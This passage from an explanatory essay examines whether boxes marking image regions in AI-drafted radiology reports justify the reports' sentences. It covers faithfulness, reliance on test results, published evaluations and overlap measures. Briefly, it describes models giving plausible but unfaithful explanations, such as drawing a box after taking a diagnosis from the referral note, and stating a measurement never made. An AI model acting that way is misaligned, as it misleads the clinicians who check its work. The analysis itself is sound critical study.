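Since boxes appear only where the model has found something, they may draw attention away from the rest of the scan. A radiologist who confirms each box in turn can feel that they have read the whole scan, and may be less likely to find a small cancer the model missed than they would be without AI. Checking one finding can also create confidence in others that nobody checked. *MIRROR*, a student project, gives the example of a generated report that correctly described an area of consolidation but also stated that the heart was less than half as wide as the chest, which the system had never measured. Confirming the consolidation on the image gives a reader a reason to trust the claim about the heart.

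Clinicians can read the image first and look at the boxes afterwards. Some already work this way with drafts written by trainees. One radiologist on Yildirim's team looks at the reason for the scan and the image, forms an opinion, and only then reads the draft's impression. The trainee in the interviews expected to go through his usual search pattern whatever the system reported. Reading the image first should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Fok and Weld report anchoring in several experiments where people saw the AI's explanation before forming their own view.

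But another radiologist on the same team goes straight to the reason for the scan and the draft's impression, and decides whether she agrees. Reading the image first also gives up much of the time the box was supposed to save. A radiologist who has already searched the whole image needs the box only when it marks something the search missed. The trainee recognized this and expected to save time only on writing the report. That may not be enough for radiologists under pressure, one of whom described working "as fast as humanly possible" and said he could read an X-ray in ten seconds.

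Experiments would be needed to measure how much attention the boxes divert and how many clinicians would still read the scan before looking at the boxes on a busy day. Yildirim and colleagues collected only opinions. The clinicians who were keenest on marked images are also the least able to follow this safer order. Doctors without training in CT can't do a proper first reading of a CT scan, so they depend on someone else to find anything the model left unmarked.

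## The case that a region shows where, but not why

Pneumonia, a collapsed part of the lung and fluid around the lung can all appear on a chest X-ray as a pale patch, or opacity, at the base of the lung. A box around the patch therefore can't support one diagnosis over the others. The diagnosis affects treatment, because antibiotics treat bacterial pneumonia but do nothing for a collapse, and a large amount of fluid may need draining.

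Huang and colleagues describe an X-ray with an opacity at the base of the left lung. The radiologist described it as unchanged and probably a long-standing collapse, and ARIVE's draft agreed. Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model in the same comparison, interpreted it as worsening pneumonia from inhaled material. A box marking the opacity would go in the same place for either draft. In another of their cases, the radiologist wrote that opacities at the lung bases might be collapse "though infection cannot be excluded", so sometimes even the whole image isn't enough to determine the cause.

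Critics of marked regions make two separate complaints. They say a region omits the features and reasoning that lead from what is visible to the diagnosis. They also say the model may not have used the region at all, even if the region looks sensible. Fixing one problem doesn't necessarily fix the other. A model could list textbook signs of pneumonia that had no influence on its answer, or it could rely entirely on the marked patch and give no reason for diagnosing pneumonia rather than lung collapse.

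### What the region leaves out

Radiologists distinguish these conditions partly by shape and partly by changes nearby. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part II)* describes a collapsed right lower lobe as a triangular opacity that has moved down and towards the spine, often with a blurred diaphragm and a lowered fissure (the boundary between two lobes). *Pulmonary nodules and pneumonia* explains that a collapsed lobe loses volume and pulls neighbouring structures towards it, whereas pneumonia can add volume and make a fissure bulge outwards. Some of this evidence may lie outside a box drawn tightly around the opacity.

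Naming a feature doesn't always settle the diagnosis either. Air-filled airways sometimes stand out as dark branches inside an opacity. Many doctors associate this with pneumonia, but *Chest imaging using signs, symbols, and naturalistic images* also lists fluid in the lung tissue, bleeding and some kinds of collapse as causes. The diagnosis may then depend on whether the patient has a fever, which no mark on the image can show.

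People who label training images mark some diagnoses without a location. For *VinDr-CXR* (2020), a public collection of chest X-rays, radiologists drew boxes around 22 kinds of finding, including collapse and fluid. They recorded pneumonia, tuberculosis and lung tumour only as labels for the whole image, based on their overall diagnostic impression. A model can learn from these boxes where an opacity is, but not what makes it pneumonia.

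In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that a heatmap can show where a network looks without showing what it does with that part of the image. In her example, a photograph of a husky produces nearly the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Anyone who saw only the "Siberian husky" heatmap might think it explained the answer. Rudin therefore objects to demonstrations that show heatmaps only for the correct label.

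The same check would work for boxes. A user could ask a model that locates phrases to find "pneumonia" in an X-ray and then to find "collapse". If both boxes mark the same opacity, neither box is a reason to prefer one diagnosis over the other. Rudin's objection applies more strongly to boxes in one respect, because heatmaps estimate what influenced the network and boxes may not even do that. But a box usually comes with a sentence, which can give reasons for a diagnosis. For example, "Triangular opacity with a lowered fissure, probably collapse" gives a radiologist two features to check.

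Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, including Rudin, built this idea into *IAIA-BL* (2021), a system for mammograms (breast X-rays). They compare the problem to classifying an antique vase. Highlighting the vase explains why someone thinks the picture contains one, but not why they think its pattern is Roman rather than Asian. Likewise, everyone may agree on where a breast lump is and still disagree about whether to biopsy it. Doctors recommend a biopsy when the chance of cancer exceeds about 2%. Their assessment depends heavily on the lump's edge, since a clear outline is more reassuring than a spiky one.

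IAIA-BL compares patches of the new image with stored examples of each type of edge. It classifies the edge based on these similarities, then uses the classification to estimate the risk of cancer. The radiologist sees the relevant area, the name of the feature and an earlier case that resembles it, and can overrule the system if it wrongly calls the edge spiky. This is much closer to a reason than a box is, although the network's measure of similarity may not match a radiologist's.

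### A convincing region that the model did not use

Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), criticise a common way of explaining medical AI. A model too complex for people to follow makes the prediction, and a simpler algorithm that has learned to approximate its outputs provides the explanation. Babic and colleagues object that reasons produced afterwards need not be the actual reasons for the prediction, or have any causal connection to it. Users wrongly believe they understand the system better, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", and may become overconfident.

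This criticism applies to some grounded models more than others. It fits *EviGround-CT* well because that system adds its masks to a finished report. MAIRA-2 produces both the text and the boxes, but it writes each box after the corresponding sentence, so the box can't have influenced that sentence. The criticism is much weaker against Tanida and colleagues' model, whose language model receives only the features of the region it describes.

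Babic and colleagues also warn that explanations of this kind can obscure the source of a mistake. Suppose a referral note reads "pneumonia?", the model writes "pneumonia at the left base" with a box around the opacity, and the patient turns out to have a collapse. Hospital staff who treat the box as a record of the model's reasoning will conclude that it misread the opacity, and may ask for more training images. If the model took the diagnosis from the note, more images may not help.

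Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar risk in court. A judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since an implausible one would at least have made the judge suspicious.

They also warn against accepting a developer's claim that a design is inherently interpretable, which would apply to IAIA-BL as much as to any grounded model. Only tests can establish faithfulness, and the results vary between systems. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the heatmaps of every medical vision-language model they examined failed at least one of three tests, while those of simpler chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

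### Why training on human-drawn boxes may not help

An annotator who draws a box around an opacity records where a person sees it. The annotator usually draws the box before the model exists, so it can't show what the model used.

In training, as with ARIVE's rewards, a model that takes the diagnosis from the referral note and then finds an opacity to match can score as well as one that works from the opacity. More annotated boxes will make both models better at drawing boxes, and so more convincing, without necessarily changing where the diagnosis comes from. Jacovi and Goldberg make this argument about systems that learn to write explanations from human examples, which they say have "no faithfulness guarantee". Such training may still sometimes improve faithfulness.

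Higher accuracy after training a model to rely on relevant image regions is not evidence that the model uses those regions. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied models that answer questions about everyday photographs. They tested two training methods that encourage models to rely on regions people considered relevant, and accuracy on a difficult test rose from 40% to 48% with one method and 49% with the other. When they repeated the training with irrelevant regions and with random ones, the gains were practically the same. They attribute the improvement to the extra training making the models rely less on shortcuts, such as guessing from the wording of the question. The study used older models and did not test medical images.

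Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested a similar idea on chest X-rays with boxes around pneumonia. In their training set, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one type of frontal view. They reversed this pattern in the test set, so a classifier that had learned to recognise the view instead of the disease would fail. Ordinary training scored 0.20, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method whose heatmaps best overlapped the boxes scored only 0.49. The best-scoring method reached 0.68, yet its heatmaps overlapped the boxes slightly less than those from ordinary training. In a second task, on enlarged hearts, two methods improved both the score and the overlap. Region training can therefore change what a classifier relies on, but overlap with expert boxes does not reliably show whether it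 has.

Evidence from a newer language model supports the same conclusion. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had three doctors draw boxes on about 12,000 brain scan images from 64 people, describe any abnormalities, grade them and classify the dementia. The model learned to write all four steps in that order, with the boxes as coordinates. Its boxes matched the doctors' poorly, with an average IoU of about 0.25. When Le-Duc and colleagues supplied the doctors' boxes instead, diagnostic accuracy rose by only about two percentage points, to 62%. Adding the doctors' descriptions raised it to 99%.

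The test images came from only nine people, and a description such as "no atrophy" (no shrinkage) almost reveals the diagnosis. Still, much more accurate locations barely changed the diagnosis. Part of the reason seems to be that the model made little use of coordinates in text, since accuracy reached 73% when the researchers highlighted the correct regions on the image itself.

Rewards for good regions and for good reports can also conflict. When Huang and colleagues removed ARIVE's reward for correct findings in the final report, the average overlap of its regions rose from 0.474 to 0.493 on 142 X-rays, but the accuracy score for the findings fell from 0.505 to 0.463. Removing the region reward made both scores slightly worse, so good regions seem to help the model report findings correctly, at least somewhat.

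Human marks can do more if training applies them to the calculation that produces the answer. An early version of IAIA-BL was accurate but relied on irrelevant parts of the mammogram. A radiologist then marked the important edges on 30 images, and Barnett and colleagues penalised the system for finding matches elsewhere. Those matches determine its answer, so the penalty affected the answer as well as the display. Training MedRegA or MAIRA-2 to predict coordinates has no such direct effect on the words they generate. *MedXplain-VQA* (2025) notes that most systems for answering medical questions do not require the regions they highlight to match what influenced the model.

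### When the clinician can simply look

One reply to these complaints is the earlier defence of boxes, that a clinician can check a finding without knowing how the model works. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, support this with the example of a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about their own role. If there really is no money, that is still a good reason to reject the proposal. They add that human experts' explanations often don't match the process behind their judgements, and people rely on those explanations anyway.

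The reply works well for findings that are plainly visible and whose names describe what is there, such as a displaced rib fracture or a large fluid collection. It also works for "opacity at the left base", but not for the further step of calling that opacity "pneumonia".

Even when a finding is visible, a successful check justifies only the sentence that was checked. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that insincere reasons are unreliable guides to action, since a manager who falsely blames a lack of money for a refusal would still refuse if money became available. Similarly, a model that copies findings from notes may keep reporting an opacity after it has cleared.

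Subtle findings are harder to defend in this way, because it matters for the patient whether the model's sentence came from the image. A clinician who looks at a faint patch and remains unsure may treat the sentence as a second opinion, which is useful only if it adds information. If the referring doctor suspected pneumonia and the model took the word from the referral note, the clinician counts the same suspicion twice.

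Predictions are a further problem because the predicted event isn't on the scan. If a system boxes an opacity and predicts that the patient will need a ventilator within two days, the clinician can confirm the opacity but not the prediction. Some diagnoses also depend on information that isn't on the scan. A box in Le-Duc and colleagues' data may show shrinkage in a brain region, but whether dementia is mild or moderate also depends on how well the person manages everyday life.

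The reply fails completely when the clinician could not have made the finding alone. This can happen because the doctor has no training in that kind of scan, or because the model has detected a pattern that no human reader can recognise. In the second case, even an expert may see nothing unusual in the box when the model is right, so an apparently empty box is no longer evidence against the sentence. Babic and colleagues nevertheless accept systems that people can't understand for some medical tasks, including detecting abnormal heart rhythms, if those systems are more accurate than simpler ones.

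## The case for trusting tested performance over explanations

Some defenders of medical AI argue that clinicians are entitled to trust a system once careful tests have shown that it works, even if no one can explain how. On this view, the main reason to trust a draft report is the system's test record, and the image region marked for a sentence is at most a convenience.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

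Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before researchers discovered how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. They prescribed both drugs because of their effects on patients. A randomised trial, which assigns patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, can show that a drug helps even when nobody can explain why.

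Convincing theories have also led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that they were wrong. In a different trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group.

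A box over a pale patch can persuade people the way these theories did. It makes the sentence look reasonable, and a reader may not check any further. Someone who takes the drug analogy seriously would instead ask whether radiologists write better reports when they use the system.

An experienced radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance but struggle to say which features led to that conclusion. Hospitals already rely on such judgements because of the radiologist's training and record, and it would be odd to demand more insight into software than into the person who signs the report.

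Insisting on explanations also has a drawback if the systems that provide them are less accurate. Suppose that a system that marks image regions with boxes finds 85 of every 100 lung cancers, and a system without boxes finds 90. A hospital that chooses the system with boxes will find fewer cancers unless the boxes help its radiologists find at least five more. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, which defends interpretability, reports that some critics regard prioritizing it as a possible "lethal prejudice".

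That criticism holds only if marking regions makes a model less accurate. This may not be true of report-drafting models, since some add their marks only after the report is finished, and rewarding ARIVE for good regions slightly improved its findings.

### Why explanations need a track record too

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that explanations cannot provide the assurance people want from them. Its example is a program that classifies skin cancers and is too complex for anyone to follow. Suppose a hospital adds a second program to explain the first, which relates a mole's size, shape and colour to the diagnosis and displays the result as a heatmap or a decision tree. The doctor believes that the display shows how the first program works, but the second program may have ignored something that mattered. The doctor can't see inside the second program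 either, so to be sure of it, they would need an explanation of that program too.

Durán and Jongsma propose computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing a program's result if the program reliably produces correct results. The evidence for this reliability comes from outside the program, so nobody has to trace its internal steps.

The argument is weaker against explanations simple enough to follow. A doctor who can add up a five-item risk score by hand doesn't need a second explanation of the addition. A box drawn on an image is harder to follow because it comes from the same neural network as the sentence it accompanies, or from another one just as hard to inspect.

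This matters most for single decisions, when a radiologist wants to use the box to confirm the model's sentence about one patient. The box has to be right for that patient, but tests can only measure how often boxes are right in general. The radiologist already had an average accuracy for sentences and now also has one for boxes. The exception is a finding that the radiologist can check by looking at the image, so tested performance matters most for findings that are hardest to check this way.

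Under reliabilism, a box can still help justify the sentence it accompanies. If tests showed that neat boxes accompany correct sentences more often than incorrect ones, a neat box would be evidence that its sentence is correct, whether or not the model had relied on the marked region.

### Averages and individual patients

A system can have an excellent record and still be wrong about a particular patient. The record can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a report-drafting model in a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. As a side project, the team, which is separate from the makers of ARIVE, had software search the drafts of 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention, without alerting anyone.

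The software had a specificity of 99.9%, meaning that it flagged almost none of the X-rays without an urgent case. But urgent cases are so rare that even a few false alarms make up a large share of the alarms. Of the 78 X-rays it flagged, 56 (72%) showed a pneumothorax according to the radiologist's final report. It also missed 9 of the 33 urgent cases. For eight of those nine, the radiologist had used words such as "small" or "uncertain", while the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax.

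A defender of tested performance can reply that the clinician should use the average for similar cases. For a flagged X-ray, that figure is 72%, and researchers can calculate separate figures for faint findings, portable machines or older patients. Doctors use drug trials in much the same way. A trial shows that a treatment helps most patients, subgroup results give a more specific estimate, and the doctor then watches how the individual responds.

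But each subdivision leaves fewer cases to judge by. Even with nearly 100,000 X-rays, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues had only 33 urgent cases for measuring how often the software missed them, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 87%. An estimate for small pneumothoraxes on portable X-rays of elderly patients would be even less certain.

AI-drafted reports also differ from drugs in that a radiologist can check a sentence against the scan before accepting it, whereas a doctor can't tell by inspecting a tablet whether it will work for a particular patient. In a trial of these drafts, radiologists correct them, so a good result supports giving drafts to radiologists who check them. The result doesn't apply to a radiologist who reads about it and stops checking.

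### Other hospitals and other uses

A pill has the same contents in every hospital, but scans vary with the machine, the patients and the way staff take them. A model can therefore perform well where its makers tested it and badly elsewhere.

MAIRA-X, the model whose reports nine radiologists compared with the originals, learned from 2.4 million studies, all from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The X-rays in that comparison all came from a single campus and year, because the clinic planned to introduce the system there first. Sharma and colleagues write that even other Mayo sites would need their own evaluations before using it. They also compared MAIRA-X with other models on the public X-rays from Boston, but only after training it further on that collection, so its good scores there don't show how it would perform in an unfamiliar hospital without such training.

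Using a model for a new purpose can be as harmful as using it in a new place. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used this prediction to decide who could go home might have sent away people who needed that care. Researchers noticed the problem because they could see how a simpler model treated asthma.

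Critics take this as proof that doctors need to understand a model. A defender of testing would reply that the test measured how well the network predicted deaths under usual care, but should have measured how patients fared when the network decided their care. A trial of the network's decisions could have revealed the danger, though perhaps only after harming someone. Understanding the model was the safer way to find it here. A box drawn on a chest X-ray would not have given doctors that understanding, because it doesn't show who received intensive care.

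A practical way to deal with changing conditions is to keep testing the system after it is in use. In an interview with Hall (2026), *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*, Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies described how this might work. A language model extracts the findings from each signed report and compares them with the AI's output. A radiologist then reviews a sample of cases where the findings match and another where they differ. Kottler said private practices could do this at scale.

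The comparison is weaker when the AI also wrote the first draft, because a radiologist who overlooks an error and signs the draft counts as agreeing fully with the AI. Automation bias would then raise the agreement rate while making the reports worse. The sample of agreeing cases is therefore the important one to check, and the reviewer should ideally read those scans without seeing the draft.

Boxes might also help with monitoring. A radiologist who repeatedly sees them outside the lungs has reason to suspect a problem with the images or the software, perhaps weeks before it shows up in the statistics.

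### When the clinician and the system disagree

The radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, including the parts that software wrote. A radiologist who disagrees with a draft and knows only the system's overall record will find it hard to know what to do.

Suppose a model and a radiologist each judge 1,000 suspected nodules. The model is right about 950 and the radiologist about 900, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 140 cases, and the model will be right in 95 of them. A radiologist who knows only these records should defer to the model whenever they disagree, so the pair will get 950 right, the same as the model alone. If the radiologist could recognise the other 45 cases, the pair would get 995 right. The track record alone can't identify those 45, so reasons for disagreeing with the model in a particular case can be very useful.

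The radiologist can find these grounds without an explanation of the model. She may notice that the supposed nodule is a nipple shadow, remember that the patient had surgery there, or find the same spot on a ten-year-old scan. A box could help by directing her attention to the right spot, or it could make the model's answer more persuasive in all 140 cases, including those 45. Only experiments with and without boxes can show which effect is stronger.

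Durán and Jongsma argue that a program's reliability justifies believing its result, but that the doctor still has to deliberate about whether to act on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but question the step from justified belief to justified action. A doctor may have good reason to believe that a nodule is harmless and still order another scan, because a missed cancer would be much worse than an unnecessary appointment. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list the gap between reliability and trust among the main concerns their commentators shared.

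They also acknowledge that a reliable system can do harm in the long run. If hospitals leave more decisions to algorithms and train their staff less thoroughly, fewer people will be able to take over when one fails. In the nodule example, a less practised radiologist would recognise fewer of the 45 cases.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds the practical objection that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate one they can't understand, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. The objection has some force, because an accurate system helps no patients if nobody uses it. But it concerns what clinicians will accept, and they might accept a worse system because the boxes it draws on images look professional.

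How much these objections matter depends on what the software does by itself. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. By this standard, software that drafts reports is safer as long as a radiologist reads the scan, but it is close to acting alone if the radiologist signs drafts after a glance.

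### Tests of AI-drafted reports

Trusting performance over explanations requires good evidence of performance. Several groups have tested AI-drafted reports, both in experiments and in ordinary hospital work. None compared the same drafts with and without marked regions, so their results are evidence about the drafts but don't show what effect the marked regions have.

Sharma and colleagues tested MAIRA-X's drafts before any radiologist had corrected them. Reviewers saw the X-rays and the report sentences, without marked regions, and did not know whether a person or MAIRA-X had written each report. They found at least one error within a sentence in 12.3% of the AI reports and 11.0% of the originals. When omissions were also counted, 79.3% of the AI reports and 84.6% of the originals needed no changes.

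These figures depend heavily on who reviews the reports. Three radiologists reviewed each report, and only one of the three noticed more than 80% of the errors. The three most senior reviewers therefore re-examined every case that anyone had marked as critical and decided by majority. The share with a critical error fell from 4.6% to 3.1% for the AI's reports and from 3.0% to 1.2% for the original ones. The relative gap widened, however, from about one and a half times as many AI reports with critical errors as originals to about two and a half times as many.

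This is a problem for the idea that test results can substitute for understanding, because tests of radiology reports usually compare one opinion with another, whereas a drug trial can count deaths. The overall figures also hide how poor MAIRA-X was at detecting misplaced tubes and catheters, an important weakness. Sharma and colleagues advise radiologists to check the position of every tube and catheter on the image. They did not measure reading time or automation bias, so the study can't show what happens when radiologists work from these drafts.

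Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied radiologists at work. Their model used X-rays and some clinical details to write plain text drafts, without marked regions, which radiologists could load into their usual reporting software and edit. The researchers compared 11,980 reports written this way with the same number that the same radiologists had written before they started using the model. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Report times didn't change over the same period for radiologists who didn't use the model, so a general speed-up in the department is an unlikely cause.

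The drafts saved time, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 8 to 51 seconds. The drafts also weren't assigned at random. Radiologists still edited them substantially, with changes amounting to 31% of the draft's word count in a typical chest report and 63% in a typical report on other parts of the body. The result therefore supports using AI to write a fast first draft that a radiologist then edits carefully.

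Other radiologists, who did not know which reports were written with the model, rated the accuracy of 400 that were and 400 that were not, and found no difference. This is reassuring about large effects on accuracy, but 400 reports per group is a small sample for detecting rare, serious errors. If 3% of reports normally contain a critical error, 400 of them will have about 12, and an increase to 18 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 reports written with the model and 16 written without it. These similar counts are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because someone has to notice an error before correcting it, and an error that began in a convincing draft may be harder to notice.

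Planting errors avoids this problem, because the researchers know where the errors are. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave one qualified radiologist and two trainees 20 chest CT scans. The readers started some reports from the usual template for a normal report and others from a simulated AI draft, which GPT-4 had made by inserting findings from the original report into that template. In half the cases, GPT-4 also introduced one to three errors. The software highlighted any text describing an abnormality, correct or not, but marked nothing on the scan.

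The median time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the drafts, although one of the three readers became slower on average. An independent radiologist found about 8 significant errors in the 30 reports that began as AI drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Acosta and colleagues did not report how many of the planted errors survived into the final reports, so we can't tell how many the readers caught. Apart from the errors GPT-4 introduced, the drafts were also unusually good because they were based on a radiologist's report. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

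The largest figures come from companies. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports preliminary results that Aidoc released on 30 November 2026 for First Read, its own report-drafting system. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which had involved First Read. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of the CT reports written with the system and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

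If these results hold up, radiologists report more accurately with a draft than without one, whereas Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues found unchanged accuracy. But better radiologists or easier scans in the First Read group could produce the same difference, and Aidoc has a commercial interest in the outcome. The results also can't isolate the effect of any marked regions, because the comparison was between using First Read and not using it.

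First Read is still an investigational product. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration gave it a Breakthrough Device Designation (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). This designation speeds up the agency's work with a developer but isn't permission to sell the product.

Kottler gave even larger numbers in the interview with Hall. She said that across eight million reports, drafts had made CT reporting 20% more efficient and X-ray reporting about 31% more efficient. She also said that detection improved by an average of 40% with AI assistance. These figures show that drafting is already happening on a very large scale. Without a description of the comparison groups, they don't show how much of the improvement is due to the drafts, and they also don't show whether marked regions contributed.

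## Do the marked regions fall on the right part of the image?

A box on healthy tissue wastes the reader's time and can make a true sentence look false. Of the four claims about a box, the claim that it is in the right place is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare the model's box with a radiologist's. Published scores range from about a quarter to nine tenths, depending mostly on what the box is meant to enclose and what counts as a success.

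### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which ARIVE's region reward also uses:

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover together

Intersection over union (IoU) is 0 for boxes that don't overlap and 1 for identical boxes. Researchers commonly count a box as correct if its IoU with the reference box is above 0.5, so a box the same size as the reference must cover more than two thirds of it to pass.

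Suppose a radiologist's box around a nodule is 20 by 20 pixels, and the model draws a 40 by 40 box that encloses it. The shared area is 400 pixels and the total area is 1,600, so the IoU is 0.25 and the model's box fails. A radiologist who looks inside the model's box will still see the nodule almost at once.

Now suppose the reference box encloses a whole lung and measures 400 by 800 pixels. The model draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to one side. The boxes share 350 × 800 = 280,000 pixels and together cover 450 × 800 = 360,000, so the IoU is about 0.78 and the box passes easily. But it only shows where the lung is, which any doctor knows, and doesn't help the reader judge whether the lung contains a lesion.

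Small targets leave much less room for error. A correctly sized lung box could be 133 pixels off to one side and still pass, but a correctly sized nodule box would fail at 7 pixels. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the target sizes.

### Organs and lesions

MedRegA, the model that writes coordinates as text, scored much higher for organs than for lesions. Wang and colleagues had it write grounded reports for 3,022 chest X-rays and compared its boxes with reference boxes around anatomical regions. By the 0.5 rule, 76.59% were correct. They also tested it on 438 tumours that doctors had marked on scans from the hospital in Guangzhou, where only 25.80% of its boxes, about 113, were correct.

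The organ figure is poor evidence that the model can show a reader where disease is, even though it is the more impressive figure. An organ box can be correct even when the sentence beside it is false. Organs also lie in roughly the same place on every frontal chest X-ray, so with a margin of 133 pixels, a program that pasted the same average lung box onto every image might do quite well.

The reference boxes also came from Chest ImaGenome, a collection used to train MedRegA in which software drew most of the boxes. The score therefore partly reflects how well MedRegA learned to reproduce that software's boxes. Matching the boxes to the right names was harder, and MedRegA scored 62.29% on it.

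The lesion figure is less bad than it looks. The average IoU for the tumours was 0.36. Boxes that pass score between 0.5 and 1, so the failing ones must have averaged between 0.13 and 0.31. That is about the same as the loose box around the nodule, so many of them may have been useful to a reader. But the same average could also come from a mixture of near misses and boxes in entirely the wrong place, which are very different errors for a clinician.

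The two tests also used different kinds of scan, so the gap between 77% and 26% doesn't come only from the difference between organs and lesions. But MedRegA also did worse on lesions in another of Wang and colleagues' tests. When they gave it a box and asked what was inside, it correctly named 73% of anatomical structures and 59% of lesions. The researchers suggest that lesions are harder because they tend to be smaller and subtler, and vary more in shape.

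InternVL, the general-purpose model that MedRegA is built on, placed 0.57% of the chest regions correctly, so training on boxes in medical images made a large difference. But InternVL is a 2024 model, so its score doesn't show what current general-purpose models can do.

### How closely radiologists agree

A reference box is one radiologist's judgement, and another might have drawn it differently. Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this variation in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*. Five chest radiologists read the same 109 X-rays in two rounds, drawing a box around the lungs and heart together and an ellipse around each abnormality.

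Trained readers agree much more closely on the outline of an organ than on the outline of a disease. The average IoU between readers was about 0.92 for the lungs and heart and 0.75 for an enlarged heart. For collapsed lung, consolidation, fluid in the lung tissue and fluid around the lung, it was between 0.25 and 0.37. The same readers marked the same X-rays throughout, so different scans can't explain this gap.

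The radiologists often disagreed about whether a finding was present. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on collapse was 0.34 in the first round and 0.25 in the second. Between the rounds, the radiologists discussed the cases that had caused the most disagreement, and everyone received written instructions. The average overlap then rose from 0.29 to 0.37 for collapse, but only from 0.36 to 0.37 for consolidation. These are rough estimates, because each is based on at most 33 X-rays.

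PadChest-GR, a public dataset for training and testing models that write grounded reports, is a much larger source of reference boxes. Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) made it from 4,555 chest X-ray studies at a Spanish hospital. A language model split the original reports into sentences with one finding each, which gave 7,037 sentences about something present and 3,422 about something absent. For each sentence about a finding that was present, two radiologists from a team of 14 independently drew tight boxes wherever they could see the finding. The dataset keeps up to two sets of boxes per sentence, one of them official.

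These radiologists had an easier task than the five in the eye-tracking study, because the sentence already told them what to look for. Still, across the 5,242 findings with a second set of boxes, the median IoU between the second set and the official one was only 0.530. A model with the same scores would fall below the usual 0.5 threshold on nearly half of the findings.

Some of the disagreement was a matter of style. For patchy disease, one radiologist might draw several small boxes and another a single large one around the whole area. The images may also have contributed to the disagreement, since many were scanned from film and the software didn't let the radiologists adjust the contrast. The median also leaves out disagreement about whether to draw a box at all. About 6,200 findings have official boxes, so roughly 1,000 of them have no second set, presumably because the other reader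 drew nothing usable.

Scores also depend on how the official set of boxes was chosen. If only one radiologist had drawn boxes, the software used those. If both had, and one set lay mostly inside the other, it used the inner set. Otherwise it chose by seniority of the radiologist, then by larger number of boxes, then by smaller total area, and it chose the remaining 7% at random. These rules favour tight boxes, so a model that draws loose but useful ones scores lower, as would a radiologist who did the same.

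A model with an IoU of around 0.53 on PadChest-GR would be about as close to the official boxes as a second radiologist is. A model could exceed this score, which is sometimes called a ceiling, by learning the preference for tight boxes from the training data, without being any better at finding disease. Above that score, a higher IoU is weak evidence that a model locates findings better. Counting the boxes that miss the finding completely would be more informative, because a difference in style can't explain a box on the wrong lung.

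Boxes are also a poor fit for some findings. Coelho de Castro and colleagues note that boxes for feeding tubes, catheters and pacemaker wires tend to be large because they have to cover the full length of a long, thin object, but the doctor usually wants to know where the tip is. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, ARIVE wrote that a feeding tube ended in the stomach, whereas the radiologist had written that the tip was outside the image. A box around the visible part of the tube would be correct for either sentence.

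In PadChest-GR, 11.7% of the positive findings have no box. Many of these are diffuse or general, such as thinning of the bones or overinflated lungs. A location score leaves them out, although a clinician still has to check them.

### Heatmaps against human readers

Researchers had compared heatmaps with radiologists' outlines before models like MedRegA and MAIRA-2 appeared. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven ways of making heatmaps for networks that classify chest X-rays. The networks had learned only which findings were present, not where they were. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as a reference, and a separate group outlined the same findings to show how well people would do. The team released part of this material as a dataset called CheXlocalize.

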